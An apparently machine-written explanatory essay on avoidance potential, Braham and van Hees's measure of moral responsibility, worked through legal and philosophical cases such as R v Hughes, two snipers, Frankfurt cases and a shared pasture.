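# Avoidance potential: how responsibility depends on what an agent could have prevented

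## What it means to say that an agent could have prevented an outcome

Moral philosophers and lawyers usually hold that people are responsible for a harm only if they had some way to avoid it. This condition is easy to apply to one person acting alone. It is harder to apply when the harm depends on several people and none of them knows what the others will do, because "she could have avoided it" then has several meanings and can be true in one sense but false in another. Avoidance potential is a measure for such cases. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) introduced it to compare an agent's options by how well each one keeps the agent from being among the causes of an outcome.

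In October 2009, a Mr Hughes was driving his family home in a camper van along the A69 in the north of England. He drove faultlessly, at 45 to 55 mph where the limit was 60. As he rounded a bend, a car veered onto his side of the road. Its driver, a Mr Dickinson, was overtired and had taken heroin. Hughes steered left, but Dickinson did nothing to avoid him and died of his injuries. Hughes had neither insurance nor a full licence, so prosecutors charged him with causing a death by driving while uninsured and unlicensed. All sides accepted that Hughes could have done nothing to avoid the collision. In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in his favour, holding that a conviction required something open to criticism in the driving itself that contributed more than minimally to the death.

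Leaving aside his lack of insurance, most people would excuse him too. He could have acted differently by holding the wheel straight instead of steering left, but once he was in the bend, he could not have prevented the crash. Nor could he then have avoided being one of its causes, although he could have done so earlier in the day by not setting out.

### Acting differently, stopping the outcome, staying out of its causes

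An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) takes from Peter van Inwagen, Bob watches robbers beat a man outside his house and decides that phoning the police isn't worth the trouble. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is dead. Bob could have acted differently by picking up the phone, and we may well blame him for not trying, but he couldn't have reached the police.

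The same entry retells a case from the philosopher William Rowe. You are on a train heading for a safe stopping place, and you throw a switch that sends it down another track, where it kills a dog. If you had left the switch alone, a man named Peter would have thrown it. Although you could have avoided any part in the dog's death, you could not have prevented it. Rowe thinks you are still responsible for the death.

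The
 words "could have" are also ambiguous. Peter van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, imagines someone saying "You could have ended my career". The sentence means that disaster came close when said to a colleague who spoke carelessly at a press conference, but that the colleague had the power to end the speaker's career when said to one who passed up a chance for revenge. Incompatibilists hold that nobody would be able to act otherwise if the past and the laws of nature fixed every event. They use "could have" to refer to a power, and van Inwagen thinks some of their opponents have misread it as referring to a near miss. He recommends writing "was able to" instead.

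Two of the more familiar principles set conditions on moral responsibility. The principle of alternate possibilities holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt 1969) named this principle and used a counterexample to argue that it is false. Van Inwagen's principle of possible prevention dates from 1978. As *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) summarises it, people are morally responsible for a consequence of what they did only if they were able, at some relevant time, to prevent it.

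Braham and van Hees require only that the agent could have cut the causal link between her own conduct and the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. Anyone who could have prevented an outcome could also have stayed out of its causes, since an outcome that never happens has no causes. But as the example of the dog on the track shows, an agent may be able to stay out of an outcome's causes without being able to prevent it. Their condition is therefore easier to satisfy than van Inwagen's principle, and in cases with several agents it will leave more people open to blame (or praise).

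### Which kind of responsibility

Van Inwagen distinguishes responsibility as duty from responsibility as fault. A father who is responsible for his daughter's education has a duty to see that she gets one, while a father who is responsible for her poor education is at fault for it. Avoidance potential concerns fault, since Braham and van Hees restrict their account to what has already happened, such as a pasture that herders have overgrazed, and leave aside obligations about the future. Van Inwagen also points out that we usually blame people for a state of affairs and not an action. If his cat dies because you broke a promise to feed it, he will say it's your fault that the cat is dead, but he is unlikely to say it's your fault that you didn't feed it.

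Braham and van Hees borrow a further distinction, between accountability and attributability, from the philosopher Gary Watson. To hold someone accountable is to treat her conduct as grounds for praising, blaming or punishing her for its results. Conduct is attributable to her when she is its author, so that others can ask what aims and values lay behind it and judge her character by the answer. We may think poorly of a person who deliberately squanders her talents and still feel that it is none of our business to hold her accountable. The fact that an agent could have avoided something bears only on her accountability.

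Braham and van Hees adopt three conditions for responsibility from earlier writers and treat them as necessary and jointly sufficient. The agent must have chosen autonomously, her conduct must have been a causal factor in the outcome, and she must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Their later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, gives an everyday example in which each condition fails. You are not responsible for a mess you made while sleepwalking, because you lacked agency. You are not responsible for President Kennedy's death if you had no involvement in it. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that she could not have stopped, or could have stopped only by seriously risking her life.

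Each condition rests on an assumption that a critic could dispute. The standard for autonomy is low. Someone who gives in to a terrible threat has still chosen autonomously, and if we excuse him, we do so because he had no reasonable alternative. The causal condition excludes vicarious responsibility, where one person answers for what another did, and Braham and van Hees adopt it without defending it. They also mostly assume away ignorance. Their agents know every option open to everyone and what would follow from each combination, and are unsure only of what the others will choose. This leaves out van Inwagen's example of a traveller who unwittingly brings home a virus that is harmless to people but kills a friend's cat. The traveller caused the death and could have avoided causing it by staying away, yet nobody would call it his fault. An account that covered him would need a condition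 about what he could have known.

### Three walkers and a trapped jogger

To say who could have avoided an outcome, we first need to list the agents' options. Braham and van Hees use game theory to do this. In an example from their companion paper, *Degrees of Causation* (2009), three people walking in the woods find an injured jogger under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes at least two people, and all three lift.

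Call the walkers Ana, Bruno and Clara. Each has two strategies, to lift or to stand back; an omission counts as a strategy like any other. A game form consists of the agents, their strategies, and a rule that fixes what happens for every combination. The rule can rest on physics, as with the weight of a trunk, or on convention, as with a committee's voting procedure. (Adding the agents' preferences turns a game form into a game.) From Ana's side it looks like this:

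| What the other two do | Ana lifts | Ana stands back |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno and Clara both lift | jogger free | jogger free |
| Only Bruno lifts | jogger free | jogger stuck |
| Only Clara lifts | jogger free | jogger stuck |
| Neither lifts | jogger stuck | jogger stuck |

Each row is a contingency, which is one combination of strategies for everyone except the agent being judged. Each of the eight results belongs to one play, which is a combination of strategies for all the agents. The play that actually occurred is at the top of the middle column.

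In this vocabulary, an outcome is a complete description of how things turned out. "Ana and Bruno freed the jogger while Clara watched" and "all three freed the jogger" are different outcomes, but the jogger is free in both. A state of affairs is a feature like this one, and one can represent it as the set of all outcomes that have it. In this example, the set has four members.

The distinction matters because a person can be responsible for one feature of an outcome and not for another. Fischer and Ravizza describe a woman, Joan, who knows that a missile is already on its way to Washington. She can deflect it to a less populous district but cannot stop it from hitting the city. If she deflects it, she may well be responsible for the fact that it hit that district rather than another, but it would be odd to hold her responsible for the fact that it hit Washington.

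Somebody also has to decide which agents to include in the game. Suppose your friend promised to water your plant, forgot, and the plant died. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so on many theories of causation her omission is as much a cause of its death as your friend's. Braham and van Hees, who take the example from the philosopher Helen Beebee, leave the Queen out of the game. They concede that prior moral expectations guide this choice, but hold that it can be justified case by case.

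The starting time matters just as much. In van Inwagen's example, an ambulance driver goes to the wrong address because methamphetamine has wrecked his memory, and the patient dies. He was unable to remember the right address while driving, but hours earlier he was able not to take the drug, and that is where his fault lies. For Hughes, a game form that starts at the bend contains no strategy that avoids the crash, but one that starts before the journey does. An earlier start gives good reason to blame the ambulance driver, but it would also mean that almost any motorist could have avoided almost any collision. So "he could have avoided it" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the moment of choice.

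### When an outcome has more causes than it needs

The causal condition needs a test of what counts as a cause. Lawyers commonly begin with the but-for test, under which one event is a cause of another if the second would not have occurred without the first.

In some cases the but-for test counts too many things as causes. If a woman asks a neighbour to collect her husband from the station and her husband dies in a crash on the way home, he would have lived but for her request. The UK Supreme Court used this example to explain why passing the test is not enough for legal causation. Hughes's driving also passed the test, but the judges remarked that Dickinson might as easily have left the road and hit a tree, and nobody would then say that whoever planted the tree had killed him.

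In the jogger case, the test counts too few things as causes. If Ana had stood back, Bruno and Clara would still have freed the jogger, and the same holds for Bruno and for Clara. No single walker's effort was necessary for the rescue, and none was sufficient on its own. Applied to each walker in turn, the test implies, absurdly, that nobody's lifting was a cause of the rescue. Such a situation is usually called overdetermination.

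*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) recounts that the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in the 1980s to replace the but-for test because of its flaws. A condition is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who regarded the whole sufficient set as the cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie later counted each element of the set as a cause.

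Braham and van Hees translate this into game forms. The actions of a group *T* of agents are sufficient for a feature *A* if, with the group's actual strategies held fixed, every outcome that can still result has *A*, whatever everyone else does. An agent makes a causal contribution to *A* if she belongs to some group whose actions are sufficient for *A*, but the actions of the other members alone are not.

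In the play where all three lift, let *T* be Ana and Bruno. If those two lift, the jogger goes free whatever Clara does, so their actions are sufficient. If we remove Ana from *T*, only Bruno's lifting is held fixed. He would fail if both women stood back, so his lifting alone is not sufficient, and Ana's lifting is a necessary element of the pair. The same argument applies to Ana and Clara and to Bruno and Clara. There are therefore three minimally sufficient pairs, and each walker belongs to two of them, so each is a cause of the rescue even though no single walker was necessary for it.

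Standing back can also be a cause. If Bruno lifts alone while the other two stand back, their standing back guarantees that the jogger stays under the trunk. Each of the two is necessary to that guarantee, and Bruno's effort is not part of the cause.

A common, stricter version of the test requires every element of the set to be necessary, which keeps bystanders, such as a child picking up twigs nearby, out of the set. Under both versions, Ana, Bruno and Clara are causes and the child is not. The choice of version matters when counting sets to measure how much each person contributed, and Braham and van Hees prefer the looser one for that purpose.

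*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test looks formal but doesn't define "sufficient". A game form does define it, because its rule specifies what follows from every combination of strategies. But someone still has to write that rule. This is trivial for a tree trunk that needs two people, while for a car crash it requires establishing what would have happened under each combination of braking and steering.

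Braham and van Hees acknowledge that conditional plans cause a different problem. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim in the morning, and another plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if the poisoner has not acted. The second assassin never fires, but his plan, treated as a strategy, guarantees the victim's death whatever the poisoner does, so the test counts him as a cause. To avoid this, they apply the test to the moves people actually made, in a model that shows the order of events.

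Even so, the NESS test is broad enough to include anything that passes the but-for test, so Hughes still counts as a cause of Dickinson's death. The judges excused him by using a narrower notion of cause, one that requires some fault in the driving. In their contrasting example, a driver doing 68 mph in a 60 mph zone hits an oncoming drunk driver's car but could have stopped in time at the legal speed. That driver is at fault, and the fault is one cause of the death. Braham and van Hees keep the broad notion and instead excuse agents who fail the condition about opportunity to avoid.

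The wording of that condition can therefore determine who is responsible. When Bruno and Clara lift, Ana can stand back and have no part in the rescue, but she cannot keep the jogger under the trunk. The same is true of each of the others. If responsibility required the power to prevent an outcome, none of the three could take any credit for the jogger being free, whereas all three can if it requires only the power to avoid being one of the causes.

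## Two snipers: avoiding a part in a death that will happen anyway

Braham and van Hees use this case to explain avoidance potential. Two snipers lie in wait for the same victim and must decide at the same moment whether to shoot. Either bullet would be fatal. Sniper 2 wants to shoot the victim personally, even if someone else shoots too, so he is certain to fire. Sniper 1 also fires, and both bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment.

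If sniper 1 had held his fire, the victim would have died anyway, so sniper 1 is not responsible for the death under van Inwagen's principle of possible prevention. If sniper 1 was just as certain to fire, then sniper 2 isn't responsible either, and two men have murdered a third without either being responsible for it. Lawyers meet the same difficulty with firing squads. *Overdetermined Atrocities* (2012) describes a hypothetical case in which eight soldiers shoot a blindfolded prisoner together. If any one of them had not taken part, she would still have died.

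One solution is to blame the pair. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), a paper in formal logic, counts a group of agents as blameable for a fact if the group had a strategy to prevent it. Neither sniper had such a strategy on his own, but the two together did, since both could have held their fire. This doesn't settle whether each man is to blame. Braham and van Hees reach a verdict on each man by changing what he must have been able to avoid to be responsible.

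### Scoring the two options

In their 2009 draft, the avoidance potential of a strategy is the number of feasible contingencies in which the agent, by playing that strategy, does not cause the state of affairs. A contingency is feasible if it belongs to some equilibrium, a play that one could expect rational agents to reach given what they want. Sniper 2 is determined to shoot, so only one contingency is feasible. Sniper 1's avoidance potential is therefore 0 if he shoots and 1 if he holds his fire.

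A count gives every feasible contingency the same weight, however unlikely it is. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use probabilities instead:

ρᵢ(A, s) = Σ pᵢ(s₋ᵢ), summed over all contingencies s₋ᵢ in hᵢ(s, A)

Here *i* is the agent, *s* is the strategy and *A* is the state of affairs. The term pᵢ(s₋ᵢ) is the probability the agent assigns to a contingency, and hᵢ(s, A) is the set of contingencies in which she does not cause *A* if she plays *s*. The result ranges from 0, when she is sure to cause *A*, to 1, when she is sure not to.

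The version of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that Braham and van Hees published in *Mind* in 2012 already relies on probabilities. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) quotes a passage from it about overused commons, in which each agent assigned some positive probability to what the others went on to do. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Beckers also takes the 2012 condition to be about the probability of causing the outcome.

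For sniper 1, let *q* be the probability that sniper 2 shoots.

| What sniper 2 does | Probability | Sniper 1 shoots | Sniper 1 holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | *q* | victim dies, sniper 1 is a cause | victim dies, sniper 1 is not a cause |
| Holds fire | 1 − *q* | victim dies, sniper 1 is a cause | victim lives |
| Avoidance potential | | 0 | *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 |

Sniper 1's shot is sufficient for the death whatever sniper 2 does, so by the NESS test it is a cause in both rows. His holding fire is never a cause, because if sniper 2 shoots, that shot is sufficient without it, and if sniper 2 doesn't shoot, the victim survives. The scores are therefore 0 and 1 whatever the value of *q*, even if sniper 1 knows that the victim will die anyway.

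According to the rule, an agent is responsible for a state of affairs if her strategy was one of its causes and some other strategy, which it would have been reasonable to demand of her, had a higher avoidance potential. Both snipers meet both conditions. The rule doesn't determine how responsible each of them is. Braham and van Hees think that avoidance potential would be a natural basis for degrees of responsibility, but they don't develop an account of such degrees.

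The measure is easy to misstate in a way that reverses the verdict. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes avoidance potential as roughly the probability that an action does not result in the outcome. On that reading, holding fire would score 1 − *q*. If sniper 2 is certain to shoot, both options would then score 0 and sniper 1 would bear no responsibility.

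Sniper 1's own desires make no difference. Even if he too was determined to kill, and so was predictably going to fire, holding fire still counts as an option for him, because Braham and van Hees apply the test of feasibility only to what other people might do. If the test also applied to him, a wish to kill strong enough to make the killing predictable would excuse it.

### How the verdict depends on the description

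Another example in the 2009 draft fits the definition badly. A woman hopes to go to a wedding with two friends. One has concert tickets and won't come. The other will come only if all three go, and otherwise prefers the cinema, so the woman goes to the cinema with her. The wedding turns out to be a wonderful party. Braham and van Hees think that she rightly blames herself for missing it, but that it would be counterintuitive to hold her responsible for the three friends not being there together. They offer this as the reason for considering only feasible contingencies.

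Yet that restriction doesn't produce the verdict they want. Her going to the cinema was sufficient to keep the three from being at the wedding together, so it was a cause. If she alone had gone to the wedding, either friend's absence would have been sufficient, and she would have played no part in the outcome. Her options score 0 and 1, as sniper 1's do. If he is responsible and she is not, something other than avoidance potential must explain the difference. An obvious candidate is that shooting someone is wrong whatever other people do, while going to the cinema is not.

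The scores also depend on sniper 2 having a choice. Suppose that a rifle on a timer takes his place. Sniper 1 is now the only agent in the game form, and the victim dies in every play. The death is guaranteed before anyone specifies what sniper 1 does, so by the definition of causal contribution his bullet is not a cause of it, and he is not responsible. When sniper 2 is a person, the game form includes his strategy of holding fire even if he is sure not to use it, and this unused strategy makes sniper 1's shot a necessary element of a sufficient set. A modeller who is certain that sniper 2 will fire must therefore express that certainty in the probabilities, not by removing his option to hold fire. The modeller could also treat the rifle as a further player that might have jammed, but it is odd for sniper 1's guilt to depend on such a choice.

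Timing causes another problem. Beckers changes the story so that sniper 1 is slightly faster. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses, and sniper 2's bullet passes overhead. Sniper 2 has attempted murder but has not killed anyone. A game form that lists only the decisions to shoot can't distinguish the two men, because they made the same decision, so it counts both as causes of the death.

Beckers therefore replaces the game form with a causal model, a set of equations that can include intermediate events, such as whether each bullet hits. But these events create a chain from holding fire to the death. If sniper 1 holds fire and sniper 2 shoots, sniper 1's bullet doesn't hit, which helps sniper 2's bullet to hit, which kills the victim. Applying the NESS test to each link would make holding fire a cause of the death, which Beckers calls absurd. It would also undo the original calculation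 by lowering the avoidance potential of holding fire to 1 − *q*. With sniper 2 certain to shoot, sniper 1 would again have no better option.

To block this, Beckers adds the condition that an action counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have brought about the outcome by the same causal route or part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim by part of the route that runs through holding fire, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause, and the scores return to 0 and 1. The scores in the two-sniper case therefore depend on exactly how causation is defined.

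### Frankfurt's counterexample

Sniper 1 could have acted differently. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 case was meant to show that a person can be responsible even without that ability. Harrison (2004), in *Moral Responsability and the Principle of Avoidable Blame*, finds the principle of alternate possibilities, which denies this, in Aristotle and Kant, and reports that philosophers accepted it almost universally until Frankfurt's article. Readers of some formal work could easily take the principle for Frankfurt's own view. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019), for example, defines blameworthiness through the principle and cites Frankfurt for the wording. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* is more careful and reports only that he acknowledged the principle's dominant role in earlier discussions.

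In Frankfurt's story, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is clearly going to decide against it. For his own reasons, Jones decides to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but since Black played no part in what Jones did, it is hard to see how Black's presence could excuse him.

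The same device works for outcomes. In the version Halpern discusses, Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not, Black would have handed him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith instead.

Braham and van Hees model this as a game between Jones and Black. As Beckers reconstructs it, their rule is that Smith dies if Jones poisons him or if Black adopts his plan. The case then has the same structure as the two snipers, with Black in the place of sniper 2. Poisoning has an avoidance potential of 0 and refraining has an avoidance potential of 1, so Jones is responsible. On this account he had a relevant alternative, because he could have left the killing to Black. Braham and van Hees therefore agree with Frankfurt that Jones is responsible, but they still require avoidability.

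Beckers objects that the same rule makes Black a cause of Smith's death, although Black never did anything. Braham and van Hees admit that their test mishandles conditional plans like Black's, but reply that only Jones's responsibility is in question. Beckers rejects this defence because it considers only the sensible results of a theory.

Beckers (2019) makes two more complaints in earlier slides, *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*. One is that Braham and van Hees assume that Jones may know all about Black, whereas the literature treats Jones's ignorance as crucial. This matters less than it seems to, because poisoning scores 0 and refraining scores 1 whatever probability Jones gives to Black's plan, and a Jones who has never heard of Black would think that refraining keeps Smith alive.

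The other complaint is more damaging. In a parallel case, Jones injects a patient with a drug the patient is allergic to, while a man behind the curtains is ready to shoot the patient if Jones doesn't inject the drug. If that man is a fixed part of the situation in the model, the patient dies whatever Jones does. No action is then necessary to guarantee the death, so Jones can never be responsible for it, whatever he believes. The same problem arises with the rifle on a timer, and Braham and van Hees avoid it only by giving Black a choice.

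They also need the death to be Black's doing if Jones refrains. That is plausible if Black would take control of Jones's body. But if Black would talk Jones into shooting, as in Halpern's version, then Jones would still choose to pull the trigger and would still be a cause. If Black's persuasion were certain to work, Jones would be a cause of the death whichever option he took. His options would all score 0, and he would not be responsible for the death.

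Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result. They measure blame by how much the agent could have lowered the probability of the outcome, so if Jones is sure that Black can and will persuade him, his degree of blameworthiness is 0. They find this reasonable because such certainty is unrealistic. If a man votes for a candidate whom the army would otherwise try to install, his blame for the result falls as the army's chance of success rises, but nobody can be sure that the army would succeed. Beckers thinks the measure is wrong about a highly trained firing squad, because it implies that if each of ten members rightly expects the others to shoot, none of them is to blame for the death.

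### Is staying out of the causes enough of an alternative?

Braham and van Hees name the philosopher John Martin Fischer as a critic of the views behind their condition. Fischer grants that the agent in a Frankfurt case may have some alternative, but regards it as only a "flicker of freedom". An alternative can explain why someone is responsible only if it is robust enough. Suppose Black watches for an involuntary blush that Jones would show before deciding against the murder. Jones's only alternative is then to blush, and it would be strange if his responsibility for a murder depended on his ability to blush.

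This objection has little force against the two snipers, because sniper 1 could have deliberately held fire on the ground that killing is wrong. It is much stronger in the blush case, where Black would step in before Jones could decide anything, so Jones seems to have only one strategy in the game form. An agent with only one strategy can never be a cause on Braham and van Hees's definition, because fixing that strategy rules out no outcomes. Jones would therefore not be responsible. Someone who shares Frankfurt's intuition will conclude that the framework presupposes what his case was meant to test.

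A similar dispute concerns action itself. Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez hold that a piece of behaviour is an action only if the agent had the power not to perform it. On their view, Frankfurt's unavoidable action is a contradiction. Shabo, in *Agency without Avoidability*, tries to defend Frankfurt's strategy against this argument. Hunt and Shabo (2012), in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, defend a different kind of case, with a "buffered" alternative. In such cases the agent could decide otherwise only after taking some earlier step, such as giving more thought to the moral reasons, and the intervener would act as soon as the agent took that step. The step is voluntary, unlike a blush, but taking it is not yet refusing to do wrong. By taking it, the agent could avoid being one of the causes of the outcome, though he would not know that the step had this effect.

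Michael Otsuka's 1998 article on the avoidability of blame, which Braham and van Hees list among the works that motivated their condition, gives one account of why the alternative matters. Otsuka holds that a person is blameworthy for an act only if she could instead have behaved in a way for which she would have been entirely blameless. Frankfurt's Jones meets this condition. If he had moved towards deciding against the murder, Black would have taken him over, and Jones would have been blameless for what followed. The case therefore isn't a counterexample to Otsuka's principle, even though Jones would have performed the same bodily movements either way. The principle appeals to fairness, since someone who would have deserved blame whatever she did can reasonably ask what her critics wanted her to do.

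Braham and van Hees's rule has the same structure. Whoever picks the best-scoring option that one could reasonably demand is not responsible for the outcome, so anyone who is responsible could have avoided responsibility by choosing differently. Their version has the advantage of being defined without mentioning blame, whereas Otsuka's needs a separate account of when people are blameless. Their version does less to answer Fischer, however. In the blush case, Jones would be blameless only because of something that happened to him, not because of anything he chose.

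Van Inwagen still holds that fault requires an alternative, but his 2025 argument does not use the principle that Frankfurt attacked. It starts from the ordinary practice of giving advice. Henry promised to feed a cat but accepted an invitation to spend the week at Camp David instead, and the cat starved. If its death is Henry's fault, he should have done something that he didn't do, such as feed it. If he should have fed it, then "You should feed the cat" would have been the right advice had he asked what to do. But advice of this kind can be right only if the person is able to follow it. If a friend has only a few hundred dollars and wants to take someone to dinner tonight, it would be absurd to tell them to go to the best restaurant in the world, in another country. So if the cat's death is Henry's fault, he was at some point able to act otherwise.

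Van Inwagen then adds a neurosurgeon, Nellie, who would have manipulated Henry's brain and reversed his decision if he had decided to stay at home. She never has to act. In van Inwagen's view, her presence means that "Stay at home and feed the cat" was not the right advice after all, because Henry couldn't have followed it. A follower of Frankfurt will resist this step, since Henry knew nothing about Nellie and broke his promise without her help. A middle position is that Henry could at least have decided to stay and ought to have done that much.

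This problem does not arise for sniper 1, because he could have followed the advice to hold his fire. Van Inwagen's new argument therefore allows the victim's death to be sniper 1's fault, although his 1978 principle does not.

Swenson, in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, defends the stricter view and tries to explain why it seems wrong. Swenson separates how responsible a person is from how many things she is responsible for, and argues that luck can affect only the number of things. On this view, sniper 1 is just as blameworthy as a lone assassin would be, but he is not to blame for the death, because by luck he was shooting beside someone else. Our conviction that he is responsible for the death would then be a mistaken response to how blameworthy he is. This is a serious alternative because it explains much of the intuition on which the case rests. Its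 drawback is that when both snipers are certain to fire, neither is responsible for the death.

### Clean hands

If sniper 1 holds fire, the victim still dies, and the only difference is that sniper 1 is not one of the killers. A critic may suspect that a measure of this kind encourages people to protect their own moral record when they could be preventing harm.

Beckers has an example in which the two differ. A bomb has three detonators and two switches, and each of two assassins controls one switch. The first detonator works if only the first switch is on, the second if only the second switch is on, and the third whenever the first switch is on. The second assassin thinks the other will turn on the first switch with probability 0.6. If he leaves his switch off, the bomb will explode with probability 0.6. He turns it on, which makes the explosion certain.

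Yet turning the switch on has the higher avoidance potential. If the second assassin turns his switch on, he is a cause only if the other switch is off, which has probability 0.4. If he leaves it off, he helps make the first detonator work, so he is a cause if the other switch is on, which has probability 0.6. Turning the switch on therefore scores 0.6, and leaving it off scores 0.4. When the first assassin leaves his switch off and the bomb explodes, the second is not responsible for the explosion, even though he guaranteed it by turning his switch on.

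As it stands, this objection does not refute the measure Braham and van Hees defined. Their game form would contain no detonators, only the rule that the bomb explodes if at least one switch is on. The two snipers case has the same rule, so turning the switch on scores 0, leaving it off scores 1, and the assassin is responsible. The objection works only if the description includes the detonators. Beckers wants that level of detail anyway, to distinguish a faster bullet from a slower one.

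But the problem returns within a game form when there is a third agent. Suppose the bomb has three switches, yours, Ana's and Bruno's, and explodes in exactly four positions: all three on, only yours on, only Ana's on, or Ana's and Bruno's on with yours off. You think it 0.6 likely that both of the others will switch on and 0.4 likely that neither will. If you leave yours off, the bomb explodes with probability 0.6. Your switch is then a cause, because yours being off and Ana's being on are together sufficient for the explosion, while Ana's being on is not sufficient alone. If you turn yours on, the bomb is certain to explode, but you are a cause only if the others stay off, because both of theirs being on is sufficient without you. The scores are again 0.4 for leaving your switch off and 0.6 for turning it on. The wiring is contrived, but it shows that avoiding being a cause and keeping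 people safe can require opposite choices.

Beckers concludes that agents should first make the outcome as unlikely as they can, and should consider the probability of causing it only when choosing between options that make it equally likely. Under this combined condition, the bomber is responsible because he raised the probability of the explosion from 0.6 to 1. Sniper 1 is also responsible, because the victim was equally likely to die whichever option he chose, and he chose the one in which he caused the death.

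Even on the original measure, though, people can act on their principles and still be responsible for an outcome they oppose. Braham and van Hees consider the 2000 US presidential election in Florida and New Hampshire, where George W. Bush won although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes. By the NESS test, the Gore voters and the Nader voters were all among the causes of Bush's victory. The Gore voters are not responsible for it, because they chose the option with the highest avoidance potential. The Nader voters are responsible, however far their views were from Bush's, because they could have voted for Gore. If they had, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat instead.

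## A shared pasture and a carjacked driver: which alternatives count

The rule that makes the Nader voters responsible compares what they did with something else they could have done. Braham and van Hees restrict this comparison in two ways. When they score an option, they consider only what the other people might feasibly do. They also count an alternative against the agent only if it is eligible, meaning it would have been reasonable to demand it of her.

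Neither restriction yields the verdict Braham and van Hees want about the missed wedding. Feasibility did not excuse the woman for the three friends not being there together. Eligibility doesn't either, because if she rightly blames herself for missing the party, going must have been something one could ask of her.

### The driver and the gun

A carjacker threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, which the carjacker says he wants for a bank robbery. The driver gives it up, the robber uses it as the getaway car, and innocent people get hurt. Refusing would have given the driver a better chance of playing no part in this. (In the 2009 draft, refusing has the "lower" avoidance potential, but this must be a slip, because the driver would then need no excuse.) Braham and van Hees excuse him because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life.

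Braham and van Hees treat unreasonable options as irrelevant to responsibility. They take this idea from a debate about freedom. S. I. Benn and W. L. Weinstein argued in 1971 that some opportunities, such as cutting off one's own ears, are irrelevant to how free a person is, because nobody in his senses would take them. The idea applies to praise too, so someone whose only way of avoiding a good result was unreasonable deserves no credit for it.

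Formally, each agent has an eligibility function, which lists the strategies one could demand of her in each contingency. Lying, for example, may be eligible if the others are about to do something seriously wrong and only a lie will stop them, and ineligible otherwise.

Eligibility has to depend on what the agent had reason to believe, as well as on what the others would have done. Suppose the carjacker was bluffing and would have walked away from anyone who said no. Refusing was then safe, but the driver couldn't have known that, so he deserves the same excuse as if the threat were real. For him to get it, the function also has to make refusal ineligible when the threat is empty.

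### Four herders

In a parable Garrett Hardin published in 1968, herders share a pasture that none of them owns, and each gains by keeping more animals until the grass is gone. Braham and van Hees make their argument about this case in general terms, but small numbers make it easier to check.

Suppose there are four herders. Each can graze three cows or hold back and graze one. Every cow earns its owner 15 coins, minus one coin for each cow on the pasture, and the herders care only about these earnings. The pasture collapses if it has to feed nine cows or more. One herder's options look like this:

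| Other herders grazing three cows | If she grazes one cow | If she grazes three cows |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 cows, collapse, she earns 5 | 12 cows, collapse, she earns 9 |
| Two | 8 cows, she earns 7 | 10 cows, collapse, she earns 15 |
| One | 6 cows, she earns 9 | 8 cows, she earns 21 |
| None | 4 cows, she earns 11 | 6 cows, she earns 27 |

Grazing three cows pays more in every row, so it is a strictly dominant strategy. All four herders choose it, the pasture collapses, and each earns 9 coins. If all four had held back, each would have earned 11 and the pasture would have survived.

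Judging one herder starts with causation. Any three herders with three cows each bring nine cows, which guarantees the collapse whatever the fourth does. Two such herders guarantee only eight cows in total, because the other two might bring one each. Every group of three is therefore minimally sufficient for the collapse. Each herder belongs to three such groups, so each is a cause.

The game has only one Nash equilibrium, a play in which nobody would gain by changing strategy alone, and in it everyone grazes three cows. The only feasible contingency is therefore that the other three each graze three cows. If she held back and grazed one, their nine cows would be sufficient without hers, and her cow would not be a necessary element of any sufficient group. Holding back scores 1 and grazing three cows scores 0.

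Holding back would have cost her 4 of her 9 coins. If we can reasonably ask this of her, she is responsible for the collapse, and the same argument applies to the other three. Yet none of them could have saved the pasture, since ten cows would also have destroyed it.

The verdict holds even if she is unsure what the others will do. Holding back never makes her a cause, so it scores 1 whatever she believes. Grazing three cows makes her a cause whenever at least two of the others do the same, so it scores less than 1 if she thinks there is any chance that they will.

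Braham and van Hees prove the general result by starting with a group of herders whose grazing is sufficient for the collapse and reducing it to the smallest subgroup that is still sufficient. Each herder in that subgroup is a cause of the collapse and had a better option, so at least one herder is responsible. Concluding that all the herders are responsible also requires assuming that each belongs to some minimally sufficient group, which might not be true of a villager whose only animal was a rabbit.

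The proof also assumes that some eligible form of restraint takes a herder out of the causes, but this assumption can fail. Braham and van Hees mention a farmer whose family would starve if he sent no cows at all, which makes that option ineligible. Suppose we add this option to the example as a third strategy, and the pasture now collapses at seven cows. If one herder brings a single cow and two neighbours bring three each, their seven cows guarantee the collapse. The neighbours' six cows alone do not, because the fourth herder might bring none. So her single cow is a cause. If she is sure that the others will graze three cows each, grazing one and grazing three both score 0, and the only option that scores 1 is grazing none, which would starve her family. None of the four is then responsible.

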